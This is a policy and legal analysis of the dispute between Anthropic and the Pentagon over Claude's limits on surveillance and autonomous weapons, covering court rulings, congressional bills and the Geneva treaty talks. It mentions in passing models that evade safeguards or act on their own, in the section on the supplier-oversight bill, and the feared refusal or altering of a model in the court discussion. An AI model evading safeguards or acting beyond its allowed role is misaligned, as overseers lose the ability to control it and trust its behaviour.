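OpenAI's surveillance limit is the best of those that still apply to much military work. It explicitly covers purchased data, it doesn't depend on the word "mass", and the company has some means of noticing a breach. OpenAI has not yet had to defend the limit against a customer who badly wants it removed. That could change if the NSA asks for OpenAI's models. The company would then have to write a new agreement with an agency whose main work is surveillance, and decide whether to include the March wording.

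## Whether one company can hold a limit against the government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the only public test so far of whether a developer can keep a limit that the government is trying to remove. Anthropic has had to defend both of its limits, and the Pentagon could do far more than stop buying from it. OpenAI's surveillance limit has not yet been challenged in this way.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

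The two limits caused no visible trouble at first. While they were in force, a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret projects. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work, and the Pentagon contract followed in July.

That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

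Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

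These two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treats it as a danger. They make more sense as pressure to sign. Hegseth could reply that an army can depend on a supplier and also distrust it, but if he feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, forcing its engineers to keep building them would have been reckless.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance is undemocratic. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

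A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer airline passengers' questions.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the possible consequences of dealing with the company.

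The formal justification came afterward, in a four-page risk memorandum that Michael wrote on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". No deal followed, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

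### Two laws and two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. In its appeals brief, Anthropic (2026) describes each law as the authority for a separate designation.

Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that foreign suppliers could leave military computer systems open to attack. It targets an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system, for instance by hiding a harmful function in it. Before excluding a supplier, the defense secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Anthropic challenged the designation under this law in the district court in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

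The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers a risk from "any person", not only an adversary, and its list of harmful acts includes "manipulate". Congress made the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that reviews these designations.

If a foreign spy agency hid a switch in a router that the Pentagon bought, both laws would apply. If an American company sold the same router openly, with a contract forbidding certain uses, the first law would hardly apply, but the second might, depending on what "manipulate" means.

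On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. But on April 8, the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Pentagon could therefore continue removing Claude despite the California ruling. It upheld the second designation in June after Anthropic asked it to reconsider, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

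### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Under the First Amendment, the government may choose its suppliers but generally may not punish a company for speaking on a matter of public concern. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Even then, the government could win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

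Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Michael said in his memorandum that the risk grew when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a security concern. She also cited the government's statement that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. She reasoned that, if so, signing would not have spared Anthropic punishment.

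That last inference is weaker than the rest, because officials might have taken Anthropic's decision to sign or refuse as a sign of how likely it was to cooperate, even though the decision would not change what the company could do to a model.

Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process by acting without giving it a chance to respond. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. That court ruled that a company was entitled to notice before the Pentagon labeled it a "Chinese military company", unless the government showed a particular need for urgency. If Anthropic had seen the memorandum in time, it could have corrected Michael's central mistake, the claim that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

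Lin held that § 3252 applies to covert acts, so a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. She also found several procedural failures. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the department's intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed a less intrusive measure.

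The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her ruling protects a company from some punishments for limiting how its AI is used, but does not require the Pentagon to accept those limits.

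Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, supported the designation but accepted part of Lin's reasoning. He agreed that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security". He objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

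Four weeks later, on September 25, the appeals court upheld the second designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government.

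The majority's argument begins with the wording of the 2018 law. Anthropic's training shapes how each new version of Claude behaves and could lead it to refuse something the Pentagon wants. The judges decided that this counts as a risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. They assumed Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

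The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. Both rulings can therefore be correct about what the statutes mean, because a company can be a supply chain risk under one law and not under the other.

The courts disagree more directly about notice and less intrusive measures. Lin faulted Hegseth for not explaining why less intrusive measures would fail. The D.C. Circuit accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have taken time and money. It also held that urgency allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterward. It considered any mistake about advance notice harmless because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's materials and responded to them without changing Hegseth's mind.

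Officials seldom reverse a decision they have publicly called "final", so a supplier that asks the same official to reconsider faces a demanding test. For the same reason, the result doesn't show much about whether an earlier hearing would have helped.

On free speech, the majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The judges had already said that the refusal prompted the designation in their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints.

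#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, would have ruled for Anthropic. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

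The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is probably missing the word "not", because Bot Mutiny quotes the opposite position from her, and the position in the summary would have given her no reason to dissent on this point.

Henderson's reading seems better for a supplier that announces its terms in advance. The majority's reading has a practical advantage, since officials rarely know a supplier's motives and a hidden refusal can harm soldiers whether or not anyone meant it to. But nearly every software company decides how the next version of its product will work. If having that control and refusing a contract term are enough to make a company a security risk, the law covers many ordinary disputes between buyers and sellers.

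### What each court made of the facts

| | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority, as Bot Mutiny reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Had Claude's restrictions blocked government work? | Only the commercial version had refused prompts, at a health agency, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem | Not among the reasons given |
| Could Anthropic alter or disable a deployed model? | No | Anthropic denied having a "kill switch"; the court looked to later versions |
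| Could Anthropic shape the next model? | Yes, but the Pentagon tests it and decides when to install it | Yes, and this supports the designation |
| What did Anthropic's question about a military operation show? | Little, because the company took no action | It was part of the Pentagon's case for distrust |

The courts differ less on these facts than on how much each one matters. The health agency in the first row is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic said that, apart from the talks over restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers on Claude's performance. The rulings contain no example of a military task that either red line had stopped.

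Lin's technical findings come mostly from declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. The government had the opportunity to contradict them but offered no evidence. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but by March 24 he was writing only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

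The fear about updates is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon tests each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. They could still miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. But that is true of every supplier's models, so the designation rested on distrust of Anthropic in particular.

Much of the distrust came from a conversation in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

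Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and its limits for the department were purely contractual, so asking people was about the only way it could learn how the military used Claude. A supplier's question about a military operation might reasonably alarm a commander, but if asking counts against a supplier, its limits become even harder to enforce.

Anthropic's limited ability to enforce its terms also weakens Hegseth's charge that it wanted "veto power" over operations. The Pentagon could have accepted the two limits and then broken them, and Anthropic would probably never have known. If Anthropic had found out, it could only have sued or stopped supplying new models. By accepting the limits, the Pentagon would mainly have given up its legal freedom and the principle that suppliers don't set conditions.

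#### Speech or refusal

The courts' main factual disagreement is about motive. Michael's March 4 email is the most revealing evidence because it isn't fully consistent with either ruling. It shows he was pleased that a contract was close, which he had no reason to be if he really thought Anthropic might poison its models. This undermines the security rationale the D.C. Circuit accepted.

But the email also supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the contract term was what mattered. Michael was apparently willing to resume business with a company that had criticized the Pentagon across the press, if they could agree on wording. Lin explained this by suggesting that the government wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and then quietly make a deal.

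The simpler explanation that Hegseth used the designation as leverage fits the sequence of events at least as well. He threatened it to get a signature, imposed it when the deadline passed, and let the talks continue. Anger at Anthropic's public statements probably made the response harsher, and that anger may explain why Trump and Hegseth went beyond any power that § 3252 gave them. On this account, the refusal caused the designation, as the majority found, but the designation's main purpose was not to protect the supply chain.

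### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

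The full court may well agree to hear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear this case without reversing the ruling. The judges had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20. The losing side could ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

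Anthropic has had far more outside support than the government. The docket shows 15 briefs filed on its side on April 22 alone, and only one for the Pentagon in the whole case. A group of former senior national security officials filed one of the 15. Leon Panetta, who ran both the CIA and the Pentagon under President Barack Obama, filed another with the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group. People who have held such jobs know what a military needs from its suppliers, so their support makes it harder to present the case as a dispute between the military and the technology industry. Still, the number of briefs is a poor guide to the law, and two of the three judges were not persuaded.

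### The price of a red line

| Measure | Whom it covered | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's ban | Every federal agency | Suspended in March; ruled unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Any dealings with Anthropic by a company that works for the military | Suspended in March; ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under the 2010 law | The Pentagon's national security systems | Suspended in March; ruled unlawful in August |
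| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' use of it there | In force; rehearing request pending |

The one surviving measure of the four achieves the Pentagon's main aim of removing Claude. The other three would have cost Anthropic much more, since it estimated the damage across its business at billions of dollars. The company has therefore lost its place in military systems over a red line in a Pentagon contract, but has kept its other customers.

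Anthropic may lose somewhat more business in practice than the legal restrictions require. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor could use Claude only for civilian work, but checking every program and subcontractor is expensive, and a mistake could endanger a defense contract. Some will find it easier to drop Claude altogether. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched to another model for non-defense work at the Food and Drug Administration.

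However, the government told Judge Lin that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown during 2026. She gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. Her reasoning is legally fair, but the growth still shows that a developer with large commercial sales can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer while the courts protect the rest of its business.

Anthropic never agreed to give up its limits. But it has not stopped the Pentagon from doing what they forbid, because the department now runs other companies' models under terms those companies negotiated, and no single supplier can prevent that.

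### Incentives for other suppliers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and $1 billion from companies that also do military work. If refusing a contract term costs the developer only the contract, it loses $100 million. If there is also a one in five chance of a designation that drives away half of the contractors' business, the expected loss rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or another $100 million. The threat doubles the expected loss from refusing, even though the Pentagon probably won't carry it out.

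Henderson similarly argued that whichever company replaced Anthropic would, if it later objected to a use of its model, have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI's limits are more vulnerable to this threat than they were in March, because a federal appeals court has since approved the designation.

A developer could settle its limits before the military comes to depend on it, but this helps only if the military can't easily demand new terms later. Anthropic's bans were in its terms from the start, and the Pentagon bought Claude anyway and later reopened the question.

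A company is safer with a limit that the Pentagon has no reason to oppose. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons is easy to keep because it forbids almost nothing new. The dispute therefore gives companies an incentive to adopt limits that look firm in public but yield in practice.

Suppliers also have reasons both to publicize a refusal and to keep it quiet. Lin's ruling protects a company that explains its refusal in public, but Michael's memorandum cited the company's public statements as evidence against it. A supplier that refuses quietly may provoke less anger, but it would have a weaker claim of retaliation if the government punished it. Voters would also be less likely to learn of the government's request.

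The designation works best against a company that holds out alone. If four leading developers insisted on the same ban on surveillance, the Pentagon could not exclude all of them without giving up most of the best American models. But each company would be tempted to sign first, as OpenAI's quick deal suggests.

Winning may have drawbacks for the Pentagon too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. A company with plenty of civilian customers might decide that military work isn't worth the risk of a designation, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. The effect could be small while the contracts are attractive and eight companies are willing to serve classified networks.

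Smaller suppliers are least able to refuse. A start-up that earned most of its income from the Pentagon could not easily wait more than six months for an appeals court ruling, as Anthropic did, and then keep paying lawyers after losing.

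## Whether law or treaty could fix the limits

If Congress outlawed the use a supplier objects to, a supplier that can't afford to defy the Pentagon would not have to. Gantt, Amodei and Michael could all accept a statute, at least in principle. Gantt wants public law to replace private limits, Amodei says he would support new civil liberties legislation, and Michael complained that Anthropic had gone beyond what Congress passed.

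In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee had not tried to regulate the technology before. However, LawAI lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the fiscal 2026 act.

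The new rules are not law yet. On July 14 a motion to begin debate in the full Senate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). As of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but only the Senate committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text, and none appears to have become public by early December. In several recent years, leaders of the two chambers have written the final bill in private talks, so a provision can disappear without a separate vote.

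### The Senate committee's rules

The committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association. Coons and Reed introduced the bill after what Coons's office called the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" (*Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). A private limit therefore seems to have added to the demand for public limits once the Pentagon attacked it, whereas Gantt feared it would weaken that demand.

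The sponsors also use the developers' argument. Their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), warns that failing to match China and Russia "risks ceding decisive military advantage", but still calls for rigorous human oversight. The committee's draft has the same mixture, as it also directs the Pentagon to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

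Under the committee's text, the Pentagon would have to ensure that people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would need ways to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The text forbids using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

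The phrase about appropriate judgment comes from the Pentagon's existing directive, which never defined it. The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), tries to define it. It puts a weapon in level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and in level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. But the levels are based on how dangerous the weapon is rather than how much a person has to decide. A drone that chooses which tanks to attack would be in level 2, and the bill doesn't say whether anyone must approve each shot.

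Coons and Reed would also have one official, the under secretary for research and engineering (currently Michael), verify a weapon before development and again before use, instead of three senior officials at each stage. He would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff only before use. His verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". But the review would become a legal duty that the Pentagon could not drop by rewriting a directive. The bill lets the under secretary waive only an updated legal review, in a real conflict or for a compelling national interest, and has no general waiver for urgent military need.

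#### Ten exceptions

Most of the bill's ten exceptions cover mines, unguided bombs, unarmed vehicles, nonlethal cyber tools and supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks. The last covers weapons that no human continuously monitors, the kind Anthropic refused to support. The defense secretary could exempt such a weapon after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the four congressional defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

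That would be a strong check if it held up in court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overrule an executive decision without passing a law, so an administration might treat a committee's objection as mere advice. An exempted weapon would still be subject to the bill's separate ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but that ban depends on the same vague phrase.

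#### The surveillance ban

The Coons-Reed ban on surveillance starts out stricter than any developer's terms. The Pentagon could not use AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That would include location records bought from a broker. The ban would also protect foreign students in the country, whom OpenAI's contract may leave out.

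The committee's version of the ban exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Agencies say they need no warrant to buy data, so an office that bought a month of a city's phone records could claim the exemption. On that reading, the ban permits any lawful surveillance, much as the Pentagon's own contract clause does. The Arms Control Association considers this version less specific on domestic surveillance than several other Democratic proposals. Congress could narrow the exemption with one sentence saying that buying data doesn't remove the need for a warrant.

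### Kelly's amendment on human responsibility

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, persuaded the committee to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. His Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines this as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the situation in which a weapon operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. The committee may have changed the details when it adopted his amendment.

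Kelly's bill is strictest about testing. Before the military could field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify it. Testers would try to defeat the weapon with jamming and false signals, and would test it again after any significant software update. The director's office is separate from the officials who buy weapons, so its certification is a better check than a review by Michael. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

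The design rules are looser, requiring that people be able to supervise and stop a weapon only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". Suppose the Army wants a drone that keeps hunting after an enemy jams its radio. Nobody can supervise the drone at that point, and the manufacturer can say that supervision was never appropriate for this design. The bill also says it does not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision is still part of their design.

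O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Senator Kelly's amendment would prevent the Pentagon from removing humans from the kill chain. If the committee kept Kelly's qualifiers, that overstates the amendment's effect. It would make it harder to field an untested weapon, but it would not guarantee that a person approves an attack. The committee approved the defense bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly himself voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran.

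### Proposals in the House, and a bill on suppliers

The House Armed Services Committee dealt more directly with software that advises people. Its version would require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including the choice of targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. This would cover a model that ranks buildings for an officer to approve, which is close to Khlaaf's main concern. But the committee left the Pentagon to decide what the policy should say. That fits Field's (2026) broader finding, in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, that the House is friendlier to industry and the Senate more rigid.

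A separate bill from two House Democrats and a Republican goes further. It would subject any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the word "or", a soldier watching 30 drones might satisfy the requirement. For the first five years, commanders would also have to confirm every AI-generated target with a non-AI source. Missile defense is exempt.

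A missile strike on a school in Iran, which killed 175 people, mostly young girls, illustrates what that second requirement could achieve. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, argues that Maven relied on outdated information, because the school had separated from a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Officers who checked a recent photograph might have noticed the change. But checking the target against the same old database would also have satisfied the bill, and they would still have hit the school.

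In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed closer oversight of the companies that supply the Pentagon's models. Their bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, among other conditions, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. A supplier would have to disclose who can access its model weights and whether its models have evaded safeguards or acted on their own. It would also have to recertify this information every 90 days and report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and serious flaws within seven days.

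Which developers are covered could depend on how a contract's "worth" is measured against the threshold. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four developers had ceilings of $200 million each, but it committed only about $2 million to each at the start. All four developers would have been covered if "worth" means the ceiling, but none would have qualified through that contract alone if it means the money committed.

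The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that the Senate committee's defense bill already had a section with a similar title in June, so the idea may pass as part of that bill. It would help the Pentagon learn when a model behaves badly, but it would not tell Congress or the supplier whether the Pentagon was using a sound model for surveillance, so it would not help secure the limits Anthropic wanted.

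### The June memorandum

While senators were drafting limits, Trump revoked safeguards on military AI that the Biden administration had introduced in October 2024. He did so in a memorandum of June 5, 2026, according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026). Trump also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If Congress passed the Senate committee's rules, the revised directive would have to comply with them, but the Pentagon would still interpret phrases such as "appropriate levels".

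The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, with narrow waivers for pressing needs. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that the order came from the Anthropic dispute. He thought it came too late to affect the lawsuits but could give the administration a second chance if it lost them.

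The order might also reach companies that are still in favor. OpenAI's contract restricts use by barring the Pentagon from deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. Officials would probably say they had agreed to that restriction, but if OpenAI later accused the Pentagon of violating it, an official could end the contract on the grounds that the complaint was an attempt to restrict the government. An executive rule has therefore made the contract's limit riskier to enforce, though Congress voted on neither the rule nor the limit.

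### The treaty talks in Geneva

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the decision.

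Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the week:

- Early in the week, most states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, it proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
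- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it called for negotiating an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer said that the result would be binding.
- By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

A group of government experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide afterward whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

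Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames both countries for the weak result but says Russia rejected the last compromises. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the result to opposition from both. American opposition alone might have been enough to block a treaty, but this was not tested because Russia also refused.

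Neither Jurist nor Løvold reports what China said. In 2018, China told the same forum that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban without giving up much.

The talks both support and complicate the developers' premise that some rivals will refuse limits. Hassabis said such rules need most nations' agreement, and most members of the convention were willing to negotiate. But the United States, which the developers want to lead in AI, was among the states that resisted.

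Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere without the countries that object. Supporters of the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines did this, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, five countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving that treaty, so even a ban that has lasted for decades can lose members when a threat grows.

European law doesn't set these limits either. The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies must follow the act only for the hospitals.

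### Comparing the four kinds of limit

| | Who can change it | How fast | Does it bind rivals? | Who can detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, usually with the president | Often a year or more | All American suppliers and agencies it covers, but no foreign state | Congress, inspectors general, sometimes courts |
| Executive directive | The president or the defense secretary | Days to months | Only the agencies under them | Mostly the agencies themselves |
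| Treaty | Its members, and each can leave | Years to write, months to leave | Only states that join | Other members, with difficulty |
| Company policy | The company | A day | Only its own customers | The company, if it can see the use |

A statute is best suited to limiting domestic surveillance, because the US would give up very little to China by accepting a limit there that China doesn't share. A clear ban would also cover suppliers that have agreed to "any lawful use", because the banned use would no longer be lawful. Congress could repeal the ban, but only by passing another law, such as the next year's defense bill.

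Autonomous weapons are harder to limit, because a rival might gain from a limit that binds only one side. A treaty could solve that problem only if its members could check on each other. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. Records of who approved each attack would help if governments at war were willing to hand them over.

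Secrecy limits detection at home too. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees on AI weapons incidents at least twice a year, but the briefings would be classified. Committee members might learn that a weapon had attacked the wrong target without voters or the company that built its model finding out.
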